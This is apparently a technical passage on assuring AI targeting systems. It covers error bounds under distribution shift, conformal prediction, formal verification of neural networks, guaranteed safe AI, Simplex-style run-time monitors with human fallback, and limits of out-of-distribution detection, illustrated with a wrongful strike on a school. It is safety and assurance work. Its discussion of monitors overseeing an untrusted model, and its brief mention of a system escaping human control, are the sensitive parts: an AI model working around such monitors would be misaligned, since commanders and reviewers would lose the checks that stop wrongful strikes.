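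Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, derive worst-case probabilities that software will run without failure over a future period. These are more useful to a commander than a long-run failure rate because they refer to the outputs the unit will act on. Such calculations do not remove the need for tests that resemble operational use. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 1993 that nobody could test a program in one environment and predict its reliability in another.

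### Error limits under distribution shift

Some limits do carry over to new conditions if one knows how far those conditions are from the tests. The usual measure is the total variation distance. *Strategic Conformal Prediction* (2024) defines it as the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)=\sup_A|P(A)-Q(A)|$$

Let $P$ be the distribution of inputs and correct answers in the tests and $Q$ the one in the field. Count each output as 0 if it is right and 1 if it is wrong. "The model errs" is then one of the events $A$, and the difference between its probabilities under $P$ and $Q$ cannot exceed the largest difference:

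$$R_q(f)\le R_p(f)+\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)$$

With a test error of 0.1% and a distance of 5%, the field error is at most 5.1%. At 5,000 outputs a day, that is up to 255 errors instead of 5. This limit assumes the worst case, in which all the probability that has moved has gone to cases where the model fails. An enemy who searches for such cases will try to bring this about.

A second limit on the error rate comes from comparing frequencies. If no pair of input and correct answer is more than 20 times as frequent in the field as in the tests, errors cannot be more than 20 times as frequent either, so an error rate of 0.1% in the tests means at most 2% in the field. When the correct answer to each input stays the same, comparing the frequencies of the inputs is enough.

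The two limits can differ greatly for the same change. Suppose half the test cases are real targets and only 2% of field cases are, but targets and non-targets each look the same as in testing. The total variation distance is 48%, so the first limit is 48.1%. Non-targets are 1.96 times as frequent as in testing and targets are rarer, so the second limit is just under 0.2%. The second limit is much better when only the frequency of familiar cases changes, but it gives no assurance if the field contains an input that never occurred in testing, because that input's frequency ratio is infinite.

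Nobody can measure either quantity for conditions that have not occurred, because that requires a sample from them. Even with a sample, the total variation distance is hard to estimate. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) calls estimating it impractical without access to the probability densities. For example, almost every intelligence report is unique, so two sets of reports from the same week share hardly any texts, and counting identical texts would put the distance between them at almost 100%. For the frequency ratio, the problem is inputs that testing missed. If a kind of input is absent from 3,000 test cases, the rule of three puts its frequency in testing at no more than 0.1%, but that frequency could also be zero, so the ratio has no upper limit.

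An assessor can sort inputs into broad categories, such as night images or reports on ports, and compare how often each occurs. The assessor must then also assume that the model is equally reliable throughout each category.

Lecture notes by Tian (2024), *Lecture 2*, give a version that separates changes in the inputs from changes in the correct answers. For a fixed model that either succeeds or fails on each case, field error is at most the sum of the test error, the distance between the input distributions, and the share of test inputs whose correct answer has changed. If 1% of the sites in the records have changed their use since the test, the 5.1% becomes 6.1%. A tester can use field data to estimate the distance between the input distributions, at least roughly, without knowing the correct answers. The extra 1% is the kind of error behind Minab, and estimating it requires someone to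 check the sites.

### Conformal prediction

The methods so far limit an average error rate. Conformal prediction gives a set of answers for each new case, chosen so that the set contains the correct answer with a stated probability. It treats the model as a black box and requires no training. The most common form, split conformal prediction, works like this for a model that identifies vehicles:

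1. Collect calibration cases that played no part in training and whose correct answers are known. The example has nine.
2. Give each case a score that grows with the model's error. A simple choice is one minus the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. Suppose the nine scores, in order, are 0.03, 0.05, 0.08, 0.12, 0.20, 0.25, 0.40, 0.55 and 0.85.
3. Choose the coverage, the share of sets that should contain the correct answer, for instance 80%. Multiply it by the number of cases plus one and round up: $0.8\times10=8$. The eighth score, 0.55, becomes the threshold.
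4. For a new case, include every answer whose score is at most 0.55. If the model gives "rocket launcher" 50%, "fuel truck" 47% and "bus" 3%, the scores are 0.50, 0.53 and 0.97, and the set contains the launcher and the fuel truck.

The guarantee comes from ranking the scores. If the new case is exchangeable with the nine others, its score is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined order. It therefore has an 8/10 probability of being among the lowest eight, in which case the set contains the correct answer. This holds even if the model's probabilities are poorly calibrated. An overconfident RLHF model gets higher scores on its mistakes, which raises the threshold and makes the sets larger.

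The method needs at least 999 calibration cases for 99.9% coverage. With fewer, the required rank is higher than the number of scores, so the set has to include every possible answer. The guarantee is an average over all cases. If 4% of cases are protected sites, a method can miss every one of them and still have 95% coverage. *Strategic Conformal Prediction* includes a version that calibrates each group separately, so that the guarantee holds within each group. This requires enough calibration cases from every group, and cases of protected sites in a new theatre may be among the hardest to collect.

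The procedure is easy to apply when a language model chooses from a fixed list of answers, but free text needs an extra step. A developer can split each calibration report into separate claims and have the model rate its confidence in each one. The report's score is the highest confidence the model gave to a false claim. The developer then sets the threshold as before, and software deletes every claim in a new report whose confidence rating does not exceed it. By the same rank argument, the remaining text contains no false claim in at least 80% of reports, or whatever share the developer chose. In hard cases, little text may remain. A new model version has different scores, so the developer has to calibrate again.

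### Conformal prediction when the conditions change

The rank argument fails if field cases tend to have higher scores than calibration cases. Tibshirani and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, repaired it for one kind of shift by giving more weight to the calibration cases that are more typical of the field. The weight of an input is its frequency ratio, $w(x)=q(x)/p(x)$. Calibration case $i$ then counts for the share

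$$\frac{w(x_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}w(x_j)+w(x_{\text{new}})}$$

The new case has a share too, and the method places it at an infinitely high score because its true score is unknown.

In the vehicle example, suppose the two highest scores came from night images, and night images are now four times as frequent relative to daytime ones as they were in calibration. The seven daytime cases then have weight 1 and the two night cases weight 4. For a new daytime image, the weights total 16, including its own. Cases scoring up to 0.55 hold 11/16 of the total, or 69%, and those up to 0.85 hold 94%, so the threshold for 80% coverage rises from 0.55 to 0.85. For a new night image, the total is 19, and all nine calibration cases hold only 79%. No finite threshold reaches 80%, so the method has to return every possible answer, which is reasonable with only two night cases to go on.

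The guarantee requires correct weights and assumes that the correct answer for each input stays the same. This is the standard covariate-shift assumption, which *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) states explicitly. A barracks that has become a school violates it because the correct answer has changed. *Conformal Prediction Under Generalized Covariate Shift with Posterior Drift* (2025) extends the method to some cases where the answers also shift, using samples from both the old and new conditions. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) notes that methods based on such weighting ratios have a large variance and do not apply where the old data fails to cover the new conditions. For example, if ten of 1,000 calibration cases have weight 100 and the rest have weight 1, the whole set is only as informative as about 39 equally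 weighted cases.

When the weights are unknown, one can still ask how much coverage the shift might cost. If all calibration cases come from the test distribution, the loss is at most the total variation distance, so a promise of 95% at a distance of 5% becomes 90%. Barber and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability*, let the user fix weights in advance, for example higher ones for recent cases, and limit the loss by a weighted sum:

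$$\text{coverage loss}\le\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i\,\mathrm{TV}(Z,Z^{i})$$

Here the weights, including that of the new case, add up to one. $Z$ is the whole series of cases including the new one, and $Z^i$ is the same series with case $i$ and the new case swapped, as the textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) sets out in its proof. If swapping doesn't change the distribution, the loss is zero. Suppose the distance is 2% for the recent half of the cases and 20% for the older half. Equal weights allow a loss of up to about 11%, while giving the recent half nine tenths of the weight lowers that limit to 3.8%. However, fewer cases then effectively determine the threshold. The user also has to guess which cases resemble the next one, and on the first day of a war the most recent cases date from peacetime.

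Total variation often exaggerates the loss. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) replaces it with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest gap between two cumulative distribution curves, which is often much smaller. In one of its examples, the older limit on the loss is too large to guarantee any coverage, while the new one supports 90% coverage. Such refinements make better use of a known shift, but someone still has to find out the correct answers in the field to measure the shift in the scores, because each score depends on a correct answer.

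### Impossibility without assumptions

Test results cannot establish a model's error rate in the field without some assumption about the field. Suppose 30% of field inputs are of a kind that never appeared in the tests. The model might answer all of them correctly or all of them wrongly. The test results and the field inputs would be the same in either case, so without knowing the correct answers for field inputs, no calculation can distinguish an error rate near zero from one near 30%. A run-time monitor might detect that the inputs are unfamiliar, but that alone would not show whether the answers are wrong.

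Ben-David, Lu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, proved related results for learning. Their learner has examples with correct answers from the old conditions and only inputs from the new ones. They considered three assumptions:

- the inputs in the two conditions are similarly distributed;
- some single rule, among those the learner can choose from, has a low error in both;
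- the correct answer to each input stays the same (covariate shift).

If either the first or the second assumption is dropped, the remaining two do not guarantee successful learning for any algorithm that has no correct answers from the new conditions. Covariate shift, on which weighted conformal prediction relies, is therefore a weak assumption on its own. The paper also proves that reweighting the old examples to match the new inputs can greatly improve learning in one task and badly damage it in another, even though the data available to the learner looks the same in both.

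*Domain Adaptation with Asymmetrically-Relaxed Distribution Alignment* (2019) accepts that the impossibility result holds in general, but adds that well-chosen further assumptions can still yield useful guarantees. For a targeting model, one assumption might be that a certain type of launcher looks the same in the new theatre as on the test range. An intelligence officer can examine that assumption and perhaps refute it, which nobody can do with a bare statement that the model is 99.9% accurate.

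*On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David and Urner, 2012) shows that even under very strong assumptions, the number of examples needed can grow without limit as the range of possible inputs grows. In some settings, however, most of these examples can be field inputs whose correct answers are unknown, and only as many examples with known answers are needed from the old conditions as in ordinary learning. Inputs recorded in the theatre from the first day can therefore be useful before anyone has established the correct answers.

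## Proving properties of the model itself

A formal guarantee holds for every input the proof covers, whereas a statistical bound may no longer hold if the mix of inputs changes. Researchers have proved useful properties of small neural networks, mostly ones that take a few numbers or a small picture as input. Language models are far larger and accept any text, and the properties that matter most in targeting have no mathematical definition.

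### How a verifier works

A verifier is a program that takes a network, a set of inputs and a property of the output. It proves that every input in the set has the property, finds a counterexample, or runs out of time. Take a single neuron with two inputs, $a$ and $b$, that computes

$$y=\max(0,\ 2a-b)$$

The $\max(0,\cdot)$ step, which engineers call a rectified linear unit (ReLU), leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Suppose $a$ lies between 0 and 1, $b$ lies between 0.5 and 1, and the property to prove is that $y$ never exceeds 2.

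One method is to bound the output. The expression $2a-b$ is largest at $a=1$, $b=0.5$, where it equals 1.5, and smallest at $a=0$, $b=1$, where it equals −1. After the ReLU, $y$ lies between 0 and 1.5, so the property holds for all of the infinitely many inputs in the set. In a larger network, the verifier computes the range of each layer's outputs from the range of the previous layer's.

Constraint solving instead searches for an input that breaks the property. If $2a-b$ is zero or negative, then $y=0$, which does not exceed 2. If it is positive, then $y=2a-b$, which exceeds 2 only if $a$ is above 1.25, outside the set. Neither case yields a counterexample, which proves the property. If the property had been that $y$ never exceeds 1, the solver would have found the counterexample $a=1$, $b=0.5$.

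Bounds become loose when neurons depend on each other. For example, if $x$ ranges from −1 to 1, $\max(0,x)$ and $\max(0,-x)$ can each reach 1, so simple bounding allows their sum to reach 2. But the two terms are never positive together, so the true maximum is 1. Splitting the range at $x=0$ and bounding each half separately gives the correct maximum. Constraint solving is exact, but $n$ ReLUs can produce up to $2^n$ cases, or about $2\times10^{90}$ for 300 ReLUs. The best current verifiers combine splitting with bounding.

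### The ACAS Xu aircraft networks

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) successfully applied constraint solving to a real design, a prototype of the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system's developers wanted to replace a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes with 45 small networks that together needed less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLUs in six hidden layers. It takes five numbers (the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds) and scores five pieces of advice, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn left or right.

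The team's solver put off splitting a ReLU into cases until it had to. After it split about a tenth of them, the bounds often settled all the rest. The team tested ten properties, including these:

| Property | Networks tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| If the other aircraft is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set limit | 45 | Proved for 41, out of time on 4 |
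| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" is never the worst-rated advice | 36 | Proved for 1, counterexamples for 35 |
| If the other aircraft is directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" (two properties) | 42 for each | Proved for all |
| If the other aircraft is near and approaching from the left, the advice is "strong right" | 1 | Proved |
| With a large vertical separation, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | Out of time |
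| With a large vertical separation after "weak left", the advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Counterexample |

An earlier certification effort ran 1.5 million simulated encounters, but these could not rule out a bad answer between the tested points. The proofs rule out such answers throughout the stated ranges. The last counterexample in the table was a real fault, an input on which the network disagreed with the lookup table. The 35 earlier counterexamples arose because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice. The team later judged this acceptable, so the property was stricter than necessary. Even with five measurable inputs, specialists did not state their requirement correctly on the first attempt.

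The 41 proofs in the first row took about 110 hours of computing. The solver used rounded arithmetic, and Katz and his co-authors say their precautions against rounding errors do not fully guarantee correct results.

### What verifiers handle in 2025 and 2026

Verifiers compete every year on common problems. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams and 25 sets of problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports 13 tools and 30 sets. The networks ranged from artificial test cases with about 100 parameters to an image classifier with 138 million. The winning tool solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. It proved that the property held in 1,982 of those it solved and found a counterexample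 in the rest.

A network's size means little without the size of the input set, and some of the problems for the largest classifier change only a single pixel. A more informative result comes from a classifier of 32-by-32-pixel images, which labelled 83.5% of test images correctly. The verifier could prove for only 66.0% of the images that the label stays correct under every possible change of up to 2/255 of the brightness range in each pixel value.

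Transformers, the type of network behind language models, are harder to verify. The contest included two transformers that classify images. They had at most 76,000 parameters and three layers, and their designers had shrunk and altered them to make proofs feasible. The language model Llama 3.1 405B has more than five million times as many parameters.

One set of problems concerns text. A language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a small network with about 4,000 parameters sorts the lists into two classes, such as medical questions and other text. The designers reworded each sentence in many ways and drew the smallest box that contained all the resulting lists. The verifier must prove that the small network gives every point in the box the same label. The proof covers only the small network, not the language model, and it does not apply to a new wording whose numbers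 fall outside the box, even if the meaning is the same.

Verifiers also have bugs. Ladner and colleagues list 94 wrong or unsupported results from the tool that came fourth and one from the winner. They would like future tools to output proofs that a separate program can check.

### Randomised smoothing

For networks too large for exact verification, there is a method that treats the network as a black box. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) applied it to ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Software makes many copies of an image, adds random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each, runs the network on all of them and returns the most common answer. *Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers* (2020) describes how the winning answer's share of the votes limits what a small change can do. If $p_A$ is the probability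 of that answer under the noise, it stays the winner for every change to the image smaller than the certified radius, which *A Certified Radius-Guided Attack Framework to Image Segmentation Models* (2023) gives as

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, and the size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in all pixel values. With $\sigma=0.5$, a 90% share gives a radius of 0.64, a 99% share gives 1.16, and a 50% share gives zero. The software must estimate $p_A$ from samples, so the guarantee holds only with high probability. It applies to the vote, not to the network's answer on the original image.

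More noise gives a larger radius but lowers accuracy. In *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020), raising $\sigma$ from 0.12 to 3 increased the average radius for correctly classified small images from 0.34 to 1.80, but fewer images were classified correctly. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, a radius of 1.80 is enough to turn one white pixel black, but not two. Nightfall changes every pixel, and lowering all 3,072 numbers in one of these images by 0.3 is a change of size 16.6, about nine times the radius.

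Competition organisers have tried to include more realistic changes, but these are small too. In one set of problems from 2026, the camera moved by about a hundredth of a millimetre. Another set, on "real-world distribution shifts", used a second network, trained to imitate slanting, to slant handwritten digits. A proof for this set covers only the images the second network can produce. A similar proof for camouflage would need a network that could produce every kind of camouflage an enemy might use.

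A larger radius would not help with concept shift. When the building at Minab became a school, the record in the database stayed the same. Because the input did not change, a certificate with any radius would correctly guarantee the same output, even though the output needed to change. With text, a very small edit can also reverse the right answer. If someone inserts "not" into "the vehicles are military" and the model gives the same assessment, it is robust to that edit but wrong.

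### Why language models resist proof

Model size is the most obvious obstacle. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends a verification method to GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters. The method checks whether the next token stays the same when the numbers that represent the prompt change very slightly. It relies on an estimate multiplied by a safety factor. Raising the factor from 1.5 to 2 removed the false certificates that sampling had found, across 450 checks, but cut the success rate for one maximum size of change from 54% to 40%. Sampling cannot rule out other false certificates, so this is well-tested evidence but not yet a formal guarantee. The method also covers only one token, while a one-page targeting report has hundreds, each of which depends on the ones before.

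A faster verifier would still have to handle open-ended input. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, which allows about $10^{47}$ prompts of ten tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier which only observes answers may have to try every prompt. The ACAS Xu proofs could cover infinitely many inputs because each input was a number within a range, and the verifier could reason about the whole range at once. Text has no such ranges, but proofs become feasible if a compact rule describes the permitted inputs, as it does for a form with fixed fields and a fixed list of entries. Intelligence reports written by people under pressure do not follow such a rule.

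Another approach is to design the model so that a small change in its input can never change its output much. The same paper argues that this suits language models poorly, because such limits overestimate how much the output can change when they are combined over many layers, and they keep the model from focusing sharply on the few words that matter.

The lack of a specification is the deepest of these problems because more computing power would not solve it. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) uses the example of a chatbot that should never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the world, and people disagree about borderline cases. "Lawful target" is at least as hard to define. Whether a building qualifies depends on its current use, the military advantage of attacking it, the number of civilians nearby, and whether the expected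 harm is excessive. Most of these facts are not in the model's input, and no formula exists for judging whether the harm is excessive.

A language model used to translate written rules into logic can change their meaning. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, found that such translations usually have correct syntax but much less often have the correct meaning. Suppose a rule requires approval from both the commander and the legal adviser, but the translation uses "or" instead of "and". A verifier could then correctly prove that the system follows the wrong rule.

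### Proving that coordinates stay inside an area

Narrower properties can be proved if a simple program, and not the language model, decides what goes to the next system. Suppose the permitted area is a rectangle between latitudes $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ and longitudes $m_1$ and $m_2$. The language model writes whatever it writes. A short program $G$ reads its text $s$ and looks for one pair of coordinates in a fixed format. If it finds exactly one pair and both numbers are within the limits, it passes on those two numbers and nothing else. Otherwise it passes on nothing. The property is

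$$\text{for all texts } s:\quad G(s)=(\ell,m)\ \Rightarrow\ \ell_1\le\ell\le\ell_2\ \text{ and }\ m_1\le m\le m_2$$

The proof is short: if $G$ passes on nothing, there is nothing to check, and otherwise it has just compared both numbers with the limits. The proof makes no assumption about $s$, so it still holds if sensors are jammed, an enemy plants misleading text, or any other model replaces the present one. Enforcing the limit in use also requires that no output bypasses $G$, which is for run-time monitors to check.

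The property is also much weaker than the one a commander wants. Coordinates inside the area can belong to the wrong building. At Minab the school stood less than 100 yards from the naval installation. Changing the third decimal place of latitude by one moves a point about 111 metres, which is more than that distance, so even a carefully drawn boundary needs finer coordinates to separate the two. A similar program can block every site on a no-strike list, but not a school missing from the list.

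### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and his co-authors want to prove more ambitious properties, about what a system does to the world and not just what it outputs. They argue that tests alone cannot give high confidence in a system's safety. Their proposal, guaranteed safe AI, has three parts:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, including what is uncertain;
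- a safety specification, which states mathematically which effects are acceptable;
- a verifier, which produces a certificate, open to audit, that the system meets the specification relative to the world model.

The certificate may be a complete proof, an upper limit on the probability of a violation, or an estimate that converges on such a limit with more computing. For a targeting system, the world model would have to predict who is in a building when a missile arrives, and the specification would say which outcomes are acceptable. The paper grades world models and specifications by how much safety they would give. The program $G$ reaches the top level for world models because its property holds in every possible world, so it needs no world model. Its specification, a hand-written rule for a limited property, is at level 3 on a scale that goes up to 7, where the specification would cover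 everything people might want.

Critics doubt that anyone can build the world model. Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the framework only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the model matches reality. He would rather put the effort into listing specific threats. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, adds that proofs work on fully specified systems of rules, while physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of rules, and accurate data about the world is hard to obtain. He advises extreme scepticism towards claims of strong guarantees in the near term. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a reply from the proposal's supporters, treats these two critiques as the most substantial.

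One of the position paper's answers to the objection about complexity is that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each step, a guarantee over $n$ steps still holds with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. This bound is useful only if $\varepsilon$ is very small. If each of 5,000 outputs a day counts as a step, the bound for the day is about 95% when $\varepsilon$ is one in 100,000, but less than 1% when $\varepsilon$ is one in 1,000.

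Dalrymple and colleagues also reply that an AI system able to carry out dangerous plans reliably must itself rely on accurate knowledge of the world, so accurate world models must be possible. This may be a fair answer for the scenarios they have in mind, in which a very capable system escapes human control. It is a weak answer for targeting, where a model can cause a disaster because its picture of the world is wrong. Their remaining, stronger reply is that every approach to safety makes assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. "No record in this database is more than a year out of date" is an assumption that someone could have checked at Minab. But checking it does not require a proof, which is close to Hatfield-Dodds's point.

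*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes guaranteed safety by design as a research goal, but notes that suitable world models remain hard to build. It also describes a less ambitious route, in which researchers extract part of what a network has learned and rewrite it as verified code. It gives the example of a physicist who can write a program for steering a rocket but not one for how she recognises her mother. By the same reasoning, verified code is well suited to converting map coordinates but poorly suited to recognising a disguised launcher.

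The largest practical test of this approach has since changed direction. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) launched the test as a programme led by Dalrymple. Ammann, its present director, recalls that the original thesis of early 2024 was meant to show that frontier AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields (in *Safeguarded AI*). According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the agency decided in late 2025 to move away from the machine-learning part of the plan and expand the part that builds mathematical tools. Dalrymple is now a technical adviser, and ARIA intends to apply the tools to cybersecurity, citing the rapid advance of frontier AI.

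In an interview about the change, ARIA (2025) said that formally verified software could close weaknesses that attackers exploit in power grids, water systems, radar and air traffic control, and that AI may make such software faster and cheaper to produce. There is some early evidence that AI can help build the verification tools, since the verifier that came second in the 2026 competition was built in two months with Claude Code, mostly using Claude Opus 4.8. But that verifier was still for small networks, and the software ARIA hopes to verify is conventional code, like $G$.

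## Limiting errors with monitors, fallbacks and human review

A program can withhold any target whose coordinates fall outside a permitted area. There must still be a way to decide what happens to withheld targets, and a way to catch errors that the program cannot recognise, such as accurate coordinates for the wrong building. Aircraft engineers have a well-tested method for the first. Armed forces rely mainly on human reviewers for the second, and at Maven's pace those reviewers would have very little time for each target.

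### Run-time assurance in aircraft

In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in a tight turn over Arizona, and his F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A system called Auto GCAS detected that the jet was about to hit the ground, rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) uses the case to introduce run-time assurance, in which a separate mechanism monitors an unverified component, in this case the pilot, and overrides it when necessary.

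The Simplex architecture, one form of this design, combines an untrusted component that does the difficult work, a simple monitor, and a fallback that takes over when the monitor finds a problem. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, trace the name to a 1998 paper and the idea of using "simplicity to control complexity" to a paper from 2001. Engineers verify the monitor and the fallback, which are small enough to verify, and can leave the untrusted component as it is.

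The standards body ASTM International has turned the design into a standard for aircraft, F3269. Nagarajan and his co-authors, who worked on its second edition, describe four trusted parts: an input manager that checks incoming data, a safety monitor, a switch, and a recovery function that keeps the system in a safe state. These parts must meet the level of assurance that the untrusted component's task requires. At every point in the intended range of operation, the developer also needs a monitor that can detect misbehaviour and a recovery function that can keep the system safe. Wherever either is missing, the developer must build it or forbid operation.

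This approach suits software that changes often. According to Hobbs and her co-authors, developers can replace the untrusted component without verifying the safety mechanism again. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) lists upgrades after certification among the benefits. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, by Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), describes a design that checks the fallback at run time, so developers don't have to verify it in advance. The paper proves that this design prevents collisions in groups of F-16s controlled by neural networks, even though the networks sometimes output unsafe commands.

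These proofs rely on physics to predict where an aircraft will be in two seconds. *GURU* (2026) extends the design to a group of learned agents in engineering, with a rules engine as the monitor and validated solvers as the fallback. Nobody has a validated solver for determining whether a building houses a command post, so the fallback in targeting has to be withholding the recommendation or handing the case to a person. F3269 allows a human to act as the recovery function, though ASTM notes that the architecture may not fit every use.

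### One recommendation, step by step

The following invented case shows how such a monitor could work in a targeting system.

1. Software confirms that all the feeds are sending data and reads the date of each record. The satellite image is three hours old. The database entry says "command post", and an analyst last confirmed it seven years ago.
2. The language model reads this material and recommends the building as a target, with coordinates, sources and a priority.
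3. The monitor compares the recommendation with fixed rules. The coordinates lie inside the permitted area, no site on the no-strike list is within 200 metres, and the cited sources exist. Another rule says that someone must have confirmed the building's use within the past year, and the recommendation fails this check.
4. The switch blocks the recommendation, so it does not reach the list of proposed targets.
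5. The fallback sends the case to an analyst, with the reason, and requests a closer image. The analyst sees a playground in the yard and removes the site.

The monitor compared two dates and did not have to judge what the building was. A short program can make that comparison reliably, whichever model wrote the recommendation. But the check depends on an accurate date field, so if a routine database update had stamped the entry with last month's date, the recommendation would have passed.

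*Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) warns that a Simplex layout alone does not establish that its parts are independent. The developer has to analyse everything the parts share, such as sensors, processors and timing, and show that the monitor detects hazards early enough. In the invented case, the model, the monitor and the analyst could all depend on the same database.

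The date check covers old records but not new mistakes. If a clinic moved into the building last week, only a person or sensor with newer information could detect the change. Under the coverage rule, the system could not recommend such a building until someone had looked at it.

### What "safe" means when waiting has a cost

Hobbs and colleagues distinguish two sets of states. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour has not hit the wall yet, so it still satisfies the rule against collisions, but no driver could now prevent one. The safe set $C_S$ contains only states from which the system keeps to the rule permanently:

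$$x(t_0)\in C_S\ \Rightarrow\ x(t)\in C_S\quad\text{for all } t\ge t_0$$

Here $x(t)$ is the state at time $t$. For a car at speed $v$ whose brakes can slow it at rate $a$, the condition is that the stopping distance, $v^2/(2a)$, is at most the distance to the wall. At 100 miles an hour with good brakes, the monitor has to start braking at least about 125 metres from the wall.

Targeting has no fallback equivalent to braking in a car. Withholding a recommendation prevents a wrongful strike but may leave a launcher free to fire, and a missed threat can be deadly, as with the drone that killed six soldiers at Port Shuaiba. "Safe" can therefore mean only that no recommendation that breaks a stated rule goes forward. The harm from delay has to be calculated separately.

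Let $p$ be the probability that a site is a real target, $L_w$ the harm of a wrongful strike and $L_m$ the harm of leaving a real target alone. Sending the recommendation forward has the lower expected harm when

$$(1-p)\,L_w<p\,L_m,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad p>\frac{L_w}{L_w+L_m}$$

A commander who considers one wrongful strike as bad as 19 missed targets should require a probability above 95% that a target is valid before striking it. This threshold works only if the probability is calibrated, and an RLHF model's may not be. The law also forbids some attacks, however the commander weighs the two errors.

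The right weights also depend on the target. Hobbs and her co-authors similarly compare Auto GCAS with a lift. A lift door that reopens needlessly does little harm, so designers accept many false alarms to avoid closing it on someone. In a fighter, a needless pull-up interrupts the mission, and one pilot said a single case would probably lead pilots to turn the system off. The designers of Auto GCAS therefore ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above "prevent collisions", and aimed for the system to act only when less than 1.5 seconds remained.

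A fixed building will still be there after someone takes a new picture, but a mobile launcher that is about to fire may be gone. A single threshold for both would be too strict for the launcher or too lax for the building. The site at Minab was fixed, so the attackers would probably have lost little except surprise by spending an extra day on checks.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Fixed rules cover only the problems that someone has listed. To catch others, a run-time monitor can measure how unusual an input is. One common method takes the model's internal representation of the input, which is a long list of numbers, and scores it by its distance from the representations of the nearest test cases. To set a threshold, the developer can score 1,000 new inputs of the familiar kind and choose the value that 950 of them fall below. The monitor then flags about 5% of familiar inputs by mistake,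 and the developer hopes that it flags most unfamiliar ones.

With 5,000 inputs a day, of which 100 are unfamiliar, a detector that catches 80% of these would produce:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar inputs | 80 | 20 |
| Familiar inputs | 245 | 4,655 |

Only a quarter of the 325 flags are correct, and reviewing them all at ten minutes each would take 54 hours. A higher threshold reduces review time but misses more unfamiliar inputs. The model may also be right about an unfamiliar input, such as a new type of truck, and wrong about a familiar building. At Minab the record had not changed, so a detector that checked only the record would have classed it as familiar.

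There are mathematical limits to such detection. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, 2024), the learner sees familiar inputs during training and must later recognise inputs from classes it has never met. The paper proves that no algorithm can learn to do this in several general settings. The simplest obstacle is overlap, when some unfamiliar inputs look exactly like familiar ones. If $\mathrm{TV}$ is the total variation distance between the two kinds of input, every detector obeys

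$$\text{share of unfamiliar inputs missed}\ \ge\ 1-\text{false alarm rate}-\mathrm{TV}$$

If the total variation distance between familiar and unfamiliar inputs is 60%, any detector with a 5% false alarm rate misses at least 35% of unfamiliar inputs. An enemy who disguises a launcher as an ordinary truck is trying to reduce that distance.

*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) shows that detection can be impossible to learn even when inputs from inside and outside the training distribution never look the same. Intuitively, a finite set of training examples does not show where the distribution ends, so an input that resembles none of them may come from outside the distribution or may just be a rare case within it.

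Fang points out that some of the conditions behind the impossibility theorems may not hold in practice, and gives conditions under which a detector can be learned. The 2025 paper turns several negative results into positive ones by using a looser definition of learning. For an assessor, this means that a claim to detect "anything unusual" needs a list of assumptions about what the unusual inputs can look like. Detecting a missing radar feed requires no such assumptions, because a program can check whether data is arriving.

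### Abstention

A model abstains when it gives no answer or marks its answer as too uncertain to use. Developers usually implement this with a threshold on the model's confidence. For example, a system might withhold the 1,000 least confident of 5,000 outputs that contain 50 errors. If the withheld outputs include 30 of the errors, the remaining 4,000 contain 20, and the error rate falls from 1% to 0.5%. If confidence is unrelated to correctness, the withheld outputs contain about ten errors, and the rate stays at about 1%. In both cases, people have to handle the 1,000 withheld outputs.

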